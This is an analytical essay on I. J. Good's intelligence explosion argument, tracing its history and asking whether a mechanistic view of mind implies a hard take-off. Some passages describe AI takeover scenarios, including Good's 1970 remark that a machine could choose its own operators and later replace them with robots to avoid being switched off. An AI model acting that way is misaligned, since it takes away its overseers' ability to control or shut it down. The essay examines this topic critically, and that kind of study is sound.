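# I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, and whether a hard take-off follows from a mechanistic view of mind

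## The claim and its terms

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one, until the newest far surpass any human being. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. It is closely tied to the philosophy of mind, because a common reason for thinking that engineers could build such machines is that the human brain is itself a kind of machine. If the mind is a physical mechanism, must the first machine as intelligent as its makers quickly lead to one far more intelligent than they are?

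Researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Many reject the idea, while ICML 2026, one of the largest machine learning conferences, included a workshop on self-improving AI.

### Four claims

Anyone who answers yes relies on four claims, which discussions of the subject often run together:

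1. Minds are mechanisms.
2. Machines can match human intelligence and exceed it.
3. Such machines would design better machines, which would design better ones again, in a series that feeds itself.
4. The series would run so fast that people could not respond.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity, could design even better machines, which could in turn design better ones, since design is one of those activities. The term "hard take-off", for a rise in machine intelligence too fast for people to respond to, comes from later writers. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, thought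 it possible that AI systems would pass the human level "very quickly by the standards of human timescales". He later titled an essay *Hard Takeoff*.

Each of the four claims could be true while the next is false. The brain might be a machine that people never manage to copy, a possibility that the philosopher David Chalmers lists in *The Singularity* (2010) among the ways to resist the argument. Machines might also overtake people and then stop improving. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *The Singularity* (2012), arranges the possible positions on a scale from no human-level AI, through human-level AI and AI above that level, to a full explosion. The blogger adds that accepting AI above the human level but rejecting the explosion may make little practical difference, because machines moderately cleverer than people could already bring many of the same benefits and harms.

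A self-reinforcing series of improvements does not have to be quick, either. According to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicts a slow take-off. Capability could also rise quickly without such a series. The same site reports that Yudkowsky now thinks human researchers may produce large enough leaps in capability through ordinary improvements to AI, before machines begin to improve themselves.

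### Mechanism and physicalism

Mechanism is the view that a mind's capacities come from parts that behave and interact according to laws, as in any other physical system. In a pendulum clock, for example, the weight, pendulum and gears fully explain how the hands move. Chalmers says that every organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception of the brain.

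Physicalism is a stronger view, that everything about minds, including consciousness, is physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) entry explains it with David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and the gaps between them, so two pictures can't differ in symmetry without differing somewhere in their dots. Physicalists hold that thoughts and feelings depend on the physical facts in the same way.

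The two views differ over consciousness. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science retells Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black and white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and looks at the sky, she seems to learn what it is like to see blue. Some philosophers conclude that conscious experience is not physical. They can still be mechanists about what brains do. Chalmers, for example, has some sympathy with dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical, but judges that the weight of evidence favours a mechanical brain.

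For the explosion argument, he also defines intelligence solely by behaviour, meaning the outputs a system produces. This is convenient because a machine with no inner life could still have a very large effect on the world. It also lets the argument start from mechanism without settling the dispute about consciousness.

Physicalism is a near-universal position within cognitive science and philosophy, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and physicalists ordinarily accept mechanism too. If mechanism implied the other three claims, most people who study the mind would be committed to a hard take-off.

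### Self-improvement, explosion and take-off

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself or builds a better successor, and the improved system then carries out the next round of improvement. Toby Ord traces the phrase to Yudkowsky's 2001 work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he includes both an AI system that reworks its own files and one that builds an entirely new system.

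The everyday example is interest on savings, which Yudkowsky uses in *Hard Takeoff*. If an investor spends the interest on a bond each year, the total paid out grows in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, where *t* is time and *m* the yearly payment. If the investor buys more bonds with it, growth at any moment depends on the sum already there:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so that *y* = e^(*mt*), starting from one unit.

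Here *m* is the rate of interest. An investor who puts 100 pounds in at 5 per cent a year for fifty years, and spends the interest each year, receives 250 pounds in interest and still has the original 100. Reinvesting the interest each year would instead turn the 100 pounds into about 1,147.

The equation determines the shape of the curve but not its rate. At 1 per cent a year, savings take about seventy years to double; at 50 per cent, they take less than two. A system could therefore improve itself recursively but very slowly. The returns might also shrink from round to round, which a fixed rate of interest rules out. Ord accordingly applies the term to cases where intelligence explodes, where progress merely speeds up by some multiple, and where the gains soon fizzle out.

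An intelligence explosion occurs when recursive self-improvement leads to a rapid rise far above human intelligence. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, describes it in the entry *Intelligence explosion* as a positive feedback loop that runs until it meets some limit. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker behaves the same way. The microphone picks up a faint sound from the speaker, the amplifier sends it back louder, and within a second or so the sound builds to a howl as loud as the equipment allows.

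Yudkowsky compares an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He says each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, those lead to 0.81 more, and so on, for a total of nine further improvements before the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the total grows without limit unless something else stops the process.

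Writers differ on how rapid the rise must be to count as an explosion. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to commentators, includes "rapid" in his definition. His original article, however, allows decades for the step from the first machine more intelligent than any human to one far beyond that, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. Writers on present-day AI tend to mean something faster. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the term means that years of advances arrive within months or less. This newer definition concerns only the pace of progress, so the explosion could begin or end at any level, whereas Good and Chalmers define it partly by its endpoint, far above human intelligence.

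A take-off is the rise of machine intelligence from about human level to far above it. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* entry defines a hard take-off as one that takes minutes, days or months, and a soft one as one that takes years or decades, though finer thresholds exist. The two differ only in speed. Both may reach the same level, but a soft take-off leaves people time to respond. A take-off can be smooth, without any sudden jump, and still become very fast towards its end, which is roughly what Christiano expects. "FOOM" is an informal synonym for a hard take-off.

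Feedback is also only one possible cause of a hard take-off. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* treats recursive self-improvement as the biggest contributor and adds others, such as a sudden gain in computing power when a system gets access to many more machines. His case for speed thus needs premises beyond the existence of a feedback loop.

Speed matters for catastrophic risk because a fast rise in capabilities leaves little time to notice and correct errors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that capabilities could grow far beyond what society can keep up with, and that humanity could lose control of superhuman systems. Ord also worries that AI may speed up capabilities development more than it speeds up safety research and deliberation inside the companies.

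### Three things called "singularity"

Much of the confusion between the four claims comes from the word "singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, then moves directly to an "intelligence explosion" that changes civilisation faster than people can understand or control. This treats acceleration, machines that improve machines, and a future beyond human understanding as one idea, whereas Yudkowsky's 2007 post separates them.

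The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the idea that technology accelerates steadily. Change speeds up because people use new technology to make the next technology; LessWrong's entry on the singularity cites more technological revolutions in the last 200 years than in the 20,000 before them. The strong form of the idea is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which forecasters can use to estimate when a given invention will arrive. Human engineers with ever better tools could keep such a curve going without any machine designing its own successor.

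Vinge used "singularity" for a point where "our models must be discarded" and prediction fails. He reported that science fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. Yudkowsky's post illustrates the reasoning with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves a person could predict only if they could play chess at its level. By the same logic, nobody can foresee what minds much cleverer than ours would do. This claim about the limits of human foresight would hold even if the cleverer minds took a century to arrive or were people with computers wired into their brains. Vinge combined the claim with Good's argument for an explosion, which he quoted, and expected a runaway that might take a month or two, or a day or two.

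The remaining sense is Good's explosion, which Chalmers treats as the core one. The three ideas support one another in their moderate forms, but Yudkowsky points out that their strong forms tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 assumes that the future remains predictable and that smarter-than-human designers do not change the pace. Evidence for a smooth exponential curve is therefore poor evidence for an explosion, which would break the curve.

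There is also a strict sense of the word, borrowed from mathematics, in which some quantity goes to infinity in a finite time. Chalmers connects it with what he calls a speed explosion, an argument that he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI systems of human level design computer chips, and that two years of their work, as they experience it, doubles the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total is

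2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time the speed has doubled infinitely often. The laws of physics forbid that outcome, as Chalmers says, though he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

He keeps the speed explosion separate from the intelligence explosion because machines could become cleverer with each generation while their hardware stayed the same, or become faster without becoming any cleverer. Vinge illustrated the second possibility by doubting that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a single human insight even after a thousand years' worth of thinking.

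## What I. J. Good argued

Good had been writing for fourteen years about machines that surpass their makers when his 1965 paper appeared. Later writers quote a single paragraph of that paper, which runs to nearly sixty pages and is mostly about memory and meaning. His earlier texts contain rougher versions of the argument, each with a different machine starting the explosion. These differences make it easier to see what Good took for granted in the 1965 paragraph.

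### Good, Turing and the war

Irving John Good (1916–2009) trained as a pure mathematician at Cambridge. In May 1941 he went to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and worked for two years under Alan Turing on the German navy's Enigma cipher. He spent the rest of the war on a second German cipher, in a section that used Colossus, a machine that compiled statistics at very high speed. According to Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, he learned his Bayesian approach to statistics from Turing. This approach treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Good revealed Turing's influence only in 1976, when he was already a well-known Bayesian. He also tended to state his expectations about machines as odds. According to Beebe's (2026) bibliography of his work, Good advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

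The documentary film-maker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Turing and Good talked about intelligent machines at Bletchley. Turing published an idea resembling an intelligence explosion before Good did. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor in which a chain reaction dies away below a critical size and keeps growing above it. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, because they produce on average less than one idea in response to each idea they receive, while a few respond with a whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be supercritical.

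Turing was blunter in a 1951 lecture, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI. He said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He expected the machines to take control at some stage. The timeline also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1949 described a critical size for automata. An automaton below that size can build only simpler automata than itself, while one above it can build a more complex automaton with greater potential, and the process can become "explosive".

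It is not established that Good got the idea from Turing or von Neumann. He knew Turing's article, because he opened his own 1962 essay with it, but there he discussed Turing's test of whether a computer can think and did not mention the pile. Barrat reports an interview in which Good said he wrote the 1965 paper because of his study of artificial neural networks. The three ideas also differ: Turing's pile concerns ideas that multiply inside one mind, von Neumann wrote about automata that build other automata, and Good's argument depends on intelligence, since he expected cleverer machines to be better designers. Still, von Neumann came close to Good's argument, closer than Turing did, and the wartime conversations make some influence from Turing plausible.

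### From a book review to the baby Newton

Good's first known remark on the subject is one sentence in his review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951), published in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. He suggested that a machine would probably cross the threshold from man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming". The sentence describes a threshold but not a series of ever better machines. Good nevertheless saw a connection, since he cited that page eleven years later in a note on the word "explosive".

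The series appears in a lecture he gave at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. The published version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is mainly about the perceptron, a network of simple artificial neurons devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. An experimenter trains it to tell one class of shapes from another by reinforcing the connections that lead to the right response. Good complained that nobody had properly reported the experimental results and that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn his theorems, but he thought the approach worth pursuing.

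Towards the end of the report, Good supposed that someone had built a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, and set it to design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Barrat dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good's talks of 1962, but it already appears in this earlier report.

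In the report, Good also defined learning in a way that resembles recursive self-improvement. He said an organisation learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for reaching some aim. It might also learn to improve how it modifies that procedure, which he called learning of type II, and so on to higher types. He linked these types to the layers of the brain's cortex, but did not use them when he discussed the intelligence explosion.

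In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1962 essay for an anthology he edited, Good described a route to the explosion in stages. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which our ancestors spent only about a million in human form. Good inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, meaning its capacity rather than anything it had learned. Engineers who solved that problem could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense. A further small percentage increase in cost would produce "the baby Newton and better". The engineers would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

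In Good's account, the engineering effort required rises steeply from the lizard to the baby and then hardly at all. His evidence is the time that evolution took, which gives some support to the idea that a brain like Newton's would be only slightly harder to build than an ordinary human brain. It is much weaker evidence about machines more intelligent than Newton, because evolution has produced no examples from which to judge the effort.

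Good said that once such a machine existed, science would "unquestionably" undergo explosive development. According to a note, "explosive" meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Fields such as medicine would make "giant strides every month", perhaps with human scientists in a minor role. He offered 1978 as his guess for the date, "for what it is worth".

Good also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. People would then be limited to machines that were extremely useful for finding information and could translate languages or write uninspired music and poetry. The main hope of an explosion in the arts and sciences would lie in specially bred men and women of genius. Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, and added that if one did, these geniuses might find a way past it.

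In another note, Good wondered whether size might impose a ceiling, because a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might run into unsolvable organisational problems, as companies and countries can when they grow too large. This would explain why people are not much more intelligent. He preferred more ordinary explanations, such as that a person with a much bigger head would be top-heavy. A physical limit like that would not apply to a machine, but Good had no direct evidence that it was what limited human intelligence.

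The anthology also printed an objection in a note signed "A. Ed." at the end of the essay. The writer was presumably A. J. Mayne, whom Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003) names as associate editor. He argued that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. In some fields human scientists might have the advantage, because they could draw on experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. His example, psychical research, now seems a poor one, but the general point still holds, because the speed of research depends on the difficulty of the problems as well as the ability of the researchers.

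### The 1965 paper

Good drafted the 1965 paper in April 1963 from talks he had given over the previous winter, so it dates from almost the same time as the essay. He began with a sentence that later writers usually leave out: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He only partly explained this claim. He wrote that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve both the social problems machines would create and those due to "microbes and men".

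In the famous paragraph two pages later, Good describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" and could therefore design "even better machines". He says there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

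Barrat points out that quotations often stop before that proviso. The condition is odd because Good expected people to learn from the machine itself how to control it, so they would have to rely on its cooperation before they had any independent way to ensure that cooperation.

Good then replied to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. If engineers could build such a machine, Good thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

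This is the closest Good comes to estimating returns, meaning how much extra intelligence a given extra effort produces. The estimate is very optimistic, since doubling the money would take the engineers from an average mind to one far beyond Newton's, and he offered no calculation for it. The 1962 essay suggests that he extrapolated from the small difference in cost between a baby and a baby Newton to minds beyond the human range.

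Good gave playful figures for the value and cost of an ultraintelligent machine. He took from another author an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative, because the human race might become redundant. Simulating every neuron of a brain, at ten dollars each, would cost about a hundred billion dollars. Good doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or 100 million pounds, before the machine had been built.

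Good's design drew much from the perceptron. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be "ultraparallel", with very many parts working at once, and to contain a vast artificial neural network. Miniature radio transmitters might connect the neurons. Instructors would teach the machine by positive and negative reinforcement, much as adults teach a child, so its builders would not have to solve every problem about meaning first. It would need to handle ordinary language easily, so that people could teach it quickly and it could later teach them.

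Mechanism matters most in Good's physical account of memory and meaning, which is based on groups of neurons that fire together. He wanted to "take more of the magic out of the brain", and he proposed the account partly to guide engineers. He did not claim to have settled whether a machine could be conscious, and he listed whether it could feel pain among the unsolved ethical problems. His paragraph on the intelligence explosion does not mention the brain. A mechanistic view of the mind helps show that somebody could build the first ultraintelligent machine, but Good drew the rest of his conclusion from the definition of ultraintelligence and the fact that design is an intellectual activity.

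Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This was his third forecast. In 1959 he had expected a really useful artificial brain to take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He had then guessed 1978. No one built an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century. Artificial neural networks did become a leading method in AI, though, and Barrat credits Good with seeing their promise.

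Good gave his forecast only slightly better than even odds, so its failure does not by itself discredit him. His conditional claim that an ultraintelligent machine would cause an explosion also remains untested, because nobody has yet had such a machine. The failure does cast doubt on his cost estimates, because they came from the same view of the problem as his dates. He expected that engineers would soon build a machine with the intelligence of a baby and would then need little extra money to go further. He was wrong by decades about the first stage, so his figure for the second deserves little weight without independent support.

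### The argument in steps

With its implicit steps filled in, the argument of 1965 runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every human being in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine is therefore a far better designer than any human being.
4. It could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The same is true of that machine and of each of its successors.
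6. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good asserted the first two steps, and his remark about "even better machines" amounts to the fourth. The fifth does not appear in the paragraph, but an explosion requires it, because without it there would be only one improvement.

The fourth step doesn't clearly follow from the third, because Good compared the machine with individuals ("any man however clever"), and individuals don't build computers on their own. The natural reasoning for the step is that people designed the first machine, so a better designer than those people should be able to improve it. This would be convincing if one person had designed it. Good knew that the work would take many people, since he wrote in the same paper that the machine would not be on the drawing board until many people had "talked big" and others had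 "built small".

Suppose a thousand engineers take ten years to build the first ultraintelligent machine, using tools and theories that thousands of others developed. The machine could be a far better engineer than any of them and still achieve less in a year than all of them together. Similarly, a chess player who can beat every member of a club one at a time may still lose to the club if its members pool their analysis over several weeks.

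Good's other texts suggest two replies. The first is that there would be more than one machine. In 1959 he expected "a great many exceedingly good ones", and in 1962 he pointed out that machines in direct communication could act as a single machine, whereas human committees rely on speech, which is slow. A thousand linked copies would match a thousand engineers much better than one machine would. But this reply depends on copies being affordable, and Good expected the first machine to be exceedingly expensive.

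The second reply is that the machine would not have to repeat its makers' work. In the 1962 essay, people teach the machine its own construction before they ask it for a better design. It would start with everything its makers had learned, and to satisfy the fourth step it would only have to add something. This seems right, but an improvement of 1 per cent would be enough to make the next machine "better", and one improvement of that size would not be an explosion.

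Even if the machine could design a better successor, it might never do so, because nobody asks it to, its owners decide against it, or nobody pays for the components. Good dealt with one case, a machine that refuses to design its own replacement, by suggesting that it could improve itself instead. Otherwise he relied on people wanting the better machine. That was a reasonable expectation for someone who thought such a machine might be worth a megakeynes, but it is a claim about human motives and budgets and does not follow from the definition of ultraintelligence.

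The fifth step has a different weakness, because each machine can be better than the last without intelligence growing very far. Suppose a single number can measure intelligence and the first ultraintelligent machine scores 1. Its successors might score 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit, or they might score 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. In both series every machine is better than the one that designed it, as Good's argument requires, but no machine in the second series reaches 2. Good's bet against a ceiling in his 1962 essay shows that he had thought about the second possibility, but he gave no argument against it in the 1965 paragraph. Chalmers later made the missing assumption an explicit premise.

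### How fast?

The speed of even the first series depends on how long each generation takes, and Good gave no figure for this in the 1965 paragraph. Ten doublings multiply the score by 1,024. If each generation of machines takes a month, that happens in ten months. If each takes ten years, because the machines have to wait for factories and experiments, it takes a century, and several generations of people would have time to respond.

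The paragraph is also an awkward basis for deriving a hard take-off, because it begins with an ultraintelligent machine that already surpasses every human being by a wide margin. Most or all of the rise from human level is therefore over before Good's explosion starts. Good covers that earlier rise in his reply to Bowden, but his guess there about double the cost is not an estimate of time. A project could cost twice as much as the previous one and take six months or thirty years.

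Good's earlier versions of the argument were more ambitious because they started from less capable machines. In 1951 the machine only had to program itself, in 1959 it only had to be "good enough", and in 1962 it had to reach the level of a baby Newton or a little above it. By raising the starting point to ultraintelligence in 1965, Good made it safer to say that the machine could improve on human designs, but he left more of the rise in machine intelligence unexplained.

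Of Good's earlier remarks about pace, the one in the 1959 report comes closest to predicting a hard take-off. He thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size. If so, the world would need "only a very short transition period" to go from no very good machine to large numbers of excellent ones. This reasoning does not depend on machines that design machines. Usefulness can rise suddenly even when the builders work at a steady rate, as it does when a bridge reaches the other bank of a river.

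Good recommended research on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers because it would lengthen the transition and give human beings a chance to adapt. He evidently thought the speed of the change depended partly on the choice of research. Later evidence counts against his premise about usefulness. Barrat, writing about fifty years later, lists speech recognition, handwriting recognition and credit approval among the uses of neural networks, and none of these required a machine with anything like human intelligence.

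In the 1962 essay, Good wrote of giant strides every month, but he was describing progress in fields such as medicine and did not say how long one machine would take to design the next. He explained "explosive" by comparison with the past. Progress could be far faster than in any science before and still take years to carry machines from human level to far above it, which would count as a soft take-off. Good's argument therefore gives some support to an explosion, if one grants the missing premises, but it is equally compatible with a fast or a slow one.

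### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good became more specific about the dangers after 1965. In a 1970 text that lukeprog quotes, he rejected the suggestion that people could simply switch off the power. The machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who did not fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. He called for an association to study the subject and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. In 1982 he was still considering whether to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems of making a machine ethical. This idea has the same circularity as his 1965 condition.

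Good's last known statement on the intelligence explosion is in a short biography he wrote in the third person in 1998, when he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for some thirty years, gave it to Barrat, who visited Virginia after Good's death, and told him that Good had changed his mind. In the biography, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, attributed it to the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings".

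Barrat calls this a U-turn, and he is the only source for it. In the words Barrat quotes, Good reversed his opinion of the outcome, but he did not withdraw his argument that machines would design better machines. He already knew of the danger, since he had mentioned extermination in 1959 and had written in 1965 that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. His view of international rivalry changed more. In 1962 he had imagined that an American and a Russian machine would meet at a summit conference, decide to join into a single machine, and perhaps open the way to world government.

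## What must be added to mechanism to reach a hard take-off

Good did not derive his intelligence explosion from a view about brains, but some later writers come closer to doing so. In a 2016 TED talk transcribed by VoiceTube, the author Sam Harris said that people who doubt that superintelligent AI is possible or inevitable must find a fault in one of "only three" assumptions, the first of which concerns what intelligence is.

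The strongest version of the inference from mechanism to a hard take-off starts with the brain. It is a physical system that produces intelligence, so matter can produce intelligence. By trial and error, evolution found one arrangement of matter that does this, so better arrangements almost certainly exist. Engineers can also build with parts that work far faster than nerve cells. Once they have a machine as capable as themselves, it can do their job faster and work on its own design. Anyone who accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion seems to need to explain where the reasoning fails.

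### A critic's list of premises

Maciej Cegłowski, who works in the software industry, gave a fuller version in a talk in Zagreb, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He finds the argument "somewhat silly", but he listed fairly what he thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom needed for it to succeed:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary though very complicated arrangement of matter, and electronic parts could in principle reproduce its behaviour.
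3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become smaller and faster by several factors of ten.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, not at the pace of a human life.
6. Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself.

His illustration is a robot that tells jokes. A team improves it daily until it is funny enough to help with its own redesign. While the researchers are home for the weekend, the robot improves its own ability to make improvements. By Monday it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human, and everyone who hears it dies laughing.

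Nobody disputes that minds exist. The premise about the brain adds a small claim to mechanism, that electronics is a suitable material for a mind. According to Chalmers, the physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system but rejects the added claim, because he holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out.

The premise that many minds are possible follows almost directly from mechanism. If intelligence depends on how the parts fit together, other arrangements should give other minds, and it would be a strange coincidence if human beings had the best one. Cegłowski compares this with speed. A motorcycle can outrun a cheetah, though someone who had only seen animals might think nothing could, and evolution had no direct path to the motorcycle. He says the cleverest possible mind might be twice as clever as a person or sixty thousand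 times as clever, and calls this "an empirical question that we don't know how to answer". If the limit is only twice the human level, the rise would end soon after it began.

Mechanism does not support the remaining three premises. The hardware premise is about the physics of computing, not the mind, so someone who believed in immaterial souls could accept it. It is also weaker than a hard take-off requires. Cegłowski asks his audience to grant only that better hardware is physically possible, and he sets economic and political limits aside. For a take-off to happen within months, somebody would have to pay for the better chips and manufacture them in that time.

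The premise about time scales is right that electronic circuits switch far faster than nerve cells. But Cegłowski points out that the argument also requires a machine that can redesign itself and move into the new version without having to relearn everything at a human pace. He doubts this, because learning about the world means watching events that take seconds or longer.

The premise that an intelligent machine would want to improve itself is a claim about the motives of machines nobody has built yet. Cegłowski's counterexample is a former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who spent his days lying around and playing *World of Warcraft*.

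### Chalmers's three steps

Chalmers divides the argument differently, into three premises. The first is that there will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than any human. The third is that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

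Chalmers qualifies each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest. He deliberately keeps the definition narrow, because his conclusion would be trivially true if anything that prevented an explosion counted as a defeater.

Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ rests on his proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis does not establish that this step is fast, so he supports the words "soon after" with a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than brains do. But "soon" may still mean decades, so a hard take-off would need a stronger premise about speed than the one he defends.

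The two lists fit together as follows.

| Premise | Where it enters Chalmers's argument | Relation to mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Minds exist | AI | An observation |
| The brain is ordinary matter | AI | Mechanism, plus a claim about electronics |
| Many minds are possible | AI+ and AI++ | Follows with little help, except for how far above us they go |
| Hardware can improve | "Soon after" | Separate empirical claim |
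| Machines work at electronic speed | "Soon after" | Separate empirical claim |
| An AI will want to improve itself | "Absent defeaters" | Separate empirical claim |
| Design ability keeps pace with intelligence | AI++ | Separate empirical claim, missing from Cegłowski's list |

The last row shows the most important difference. Cegłowski's six premises give an AI room to improve, fast hardware and the desire to use it, but they don't guarantee continued success. All six could be true of a machine that tries to improve itself at great speed and gets almost nowhere. Cegłowski notices this gap later in the talk, when he points out that nobody can find the part of their own brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and become the world's greatest neurosurgeon by repeating the procedure. He says a hard take-off needs some feature of the AI that "can be repeatedly optimized" to make it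 better at improving itself.

A hard take-off also requires the right abilities to grow. Chalmers points out that people care about an explosion because of abilities such as doing science or waging war, and getting better at most of these does not help to improve them further. They would grow explosively only if they improved along with an ability that does support its own improvement, such as programming. This condition is easy to overlook, as in the story of the joke-telling robot, which spends its weekend getting better at optimisation and is assumed to get funnier at the same rate.

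### Mechanistic worlds without a hard take-off

Mechanism does not entail a hard take-off, because there are several coherent scenarios in which mechanism is true and no hard take-off occurs. One such scenario would be enough to refute the entailment.

Good's argument allows the gains to shrink from one machine to the next. Even if brains and computers both consist of law-governed parts, this could happen once the easy improvements have been made, and the machines would then level off a little above the best human scientists.

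The gains might instead persist, but with each generation needing larger experiments than the last, so the wait between generations would grow from two years to five and then to fifteen. Machines would still far surpass people, but only after a century or more.

Machines might also be able to improve themselves quickly but never do so. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who thought minds were entirely mechanical, offered an analogy in a public conversation with Chalmers, which Brockman (2019) published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* Dennett said that a bridge across the Atlantic is possible, but that nobody will build one in the next thousand years because it would cost too much and be foolish. He called human beings "robots made of robots made of robots", with "no secret ingredients", but still expected that we would never see a conscious machine, partly because the world already has plenty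 of conscious agents, and better ones than we would make.

Dennett's forecast was about conscious machines, so he did not directly deny the intelligence explosion. But his forecast shows that a mechanist can consistently accept that something is possible and deny that it will happen. In *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*, Masley, a physicalist, concludes that a machine could in principle do everything a brain does, but adds that such a machine might be thousands of years away or might arrive tomorrow.

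Someone who thinks mechanism entails a hard take-off could reply that the laws of our own world rule these worlds out, even though they are easy to describe. That may be true. A complete physical description might show, for instance, that the gains from redesign never shrink. But the argument would then depend on that description. Mechanism is only the claim that minds obey some set of laws, and it leaves open what those laws imply about later generations of machines.

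### Whether the air would burn

Cegłowski opens his talk with a case in which physicists faced the same kind of gap. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy, about 17.7 million electronvolts in the reaction Cegłowski gives. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

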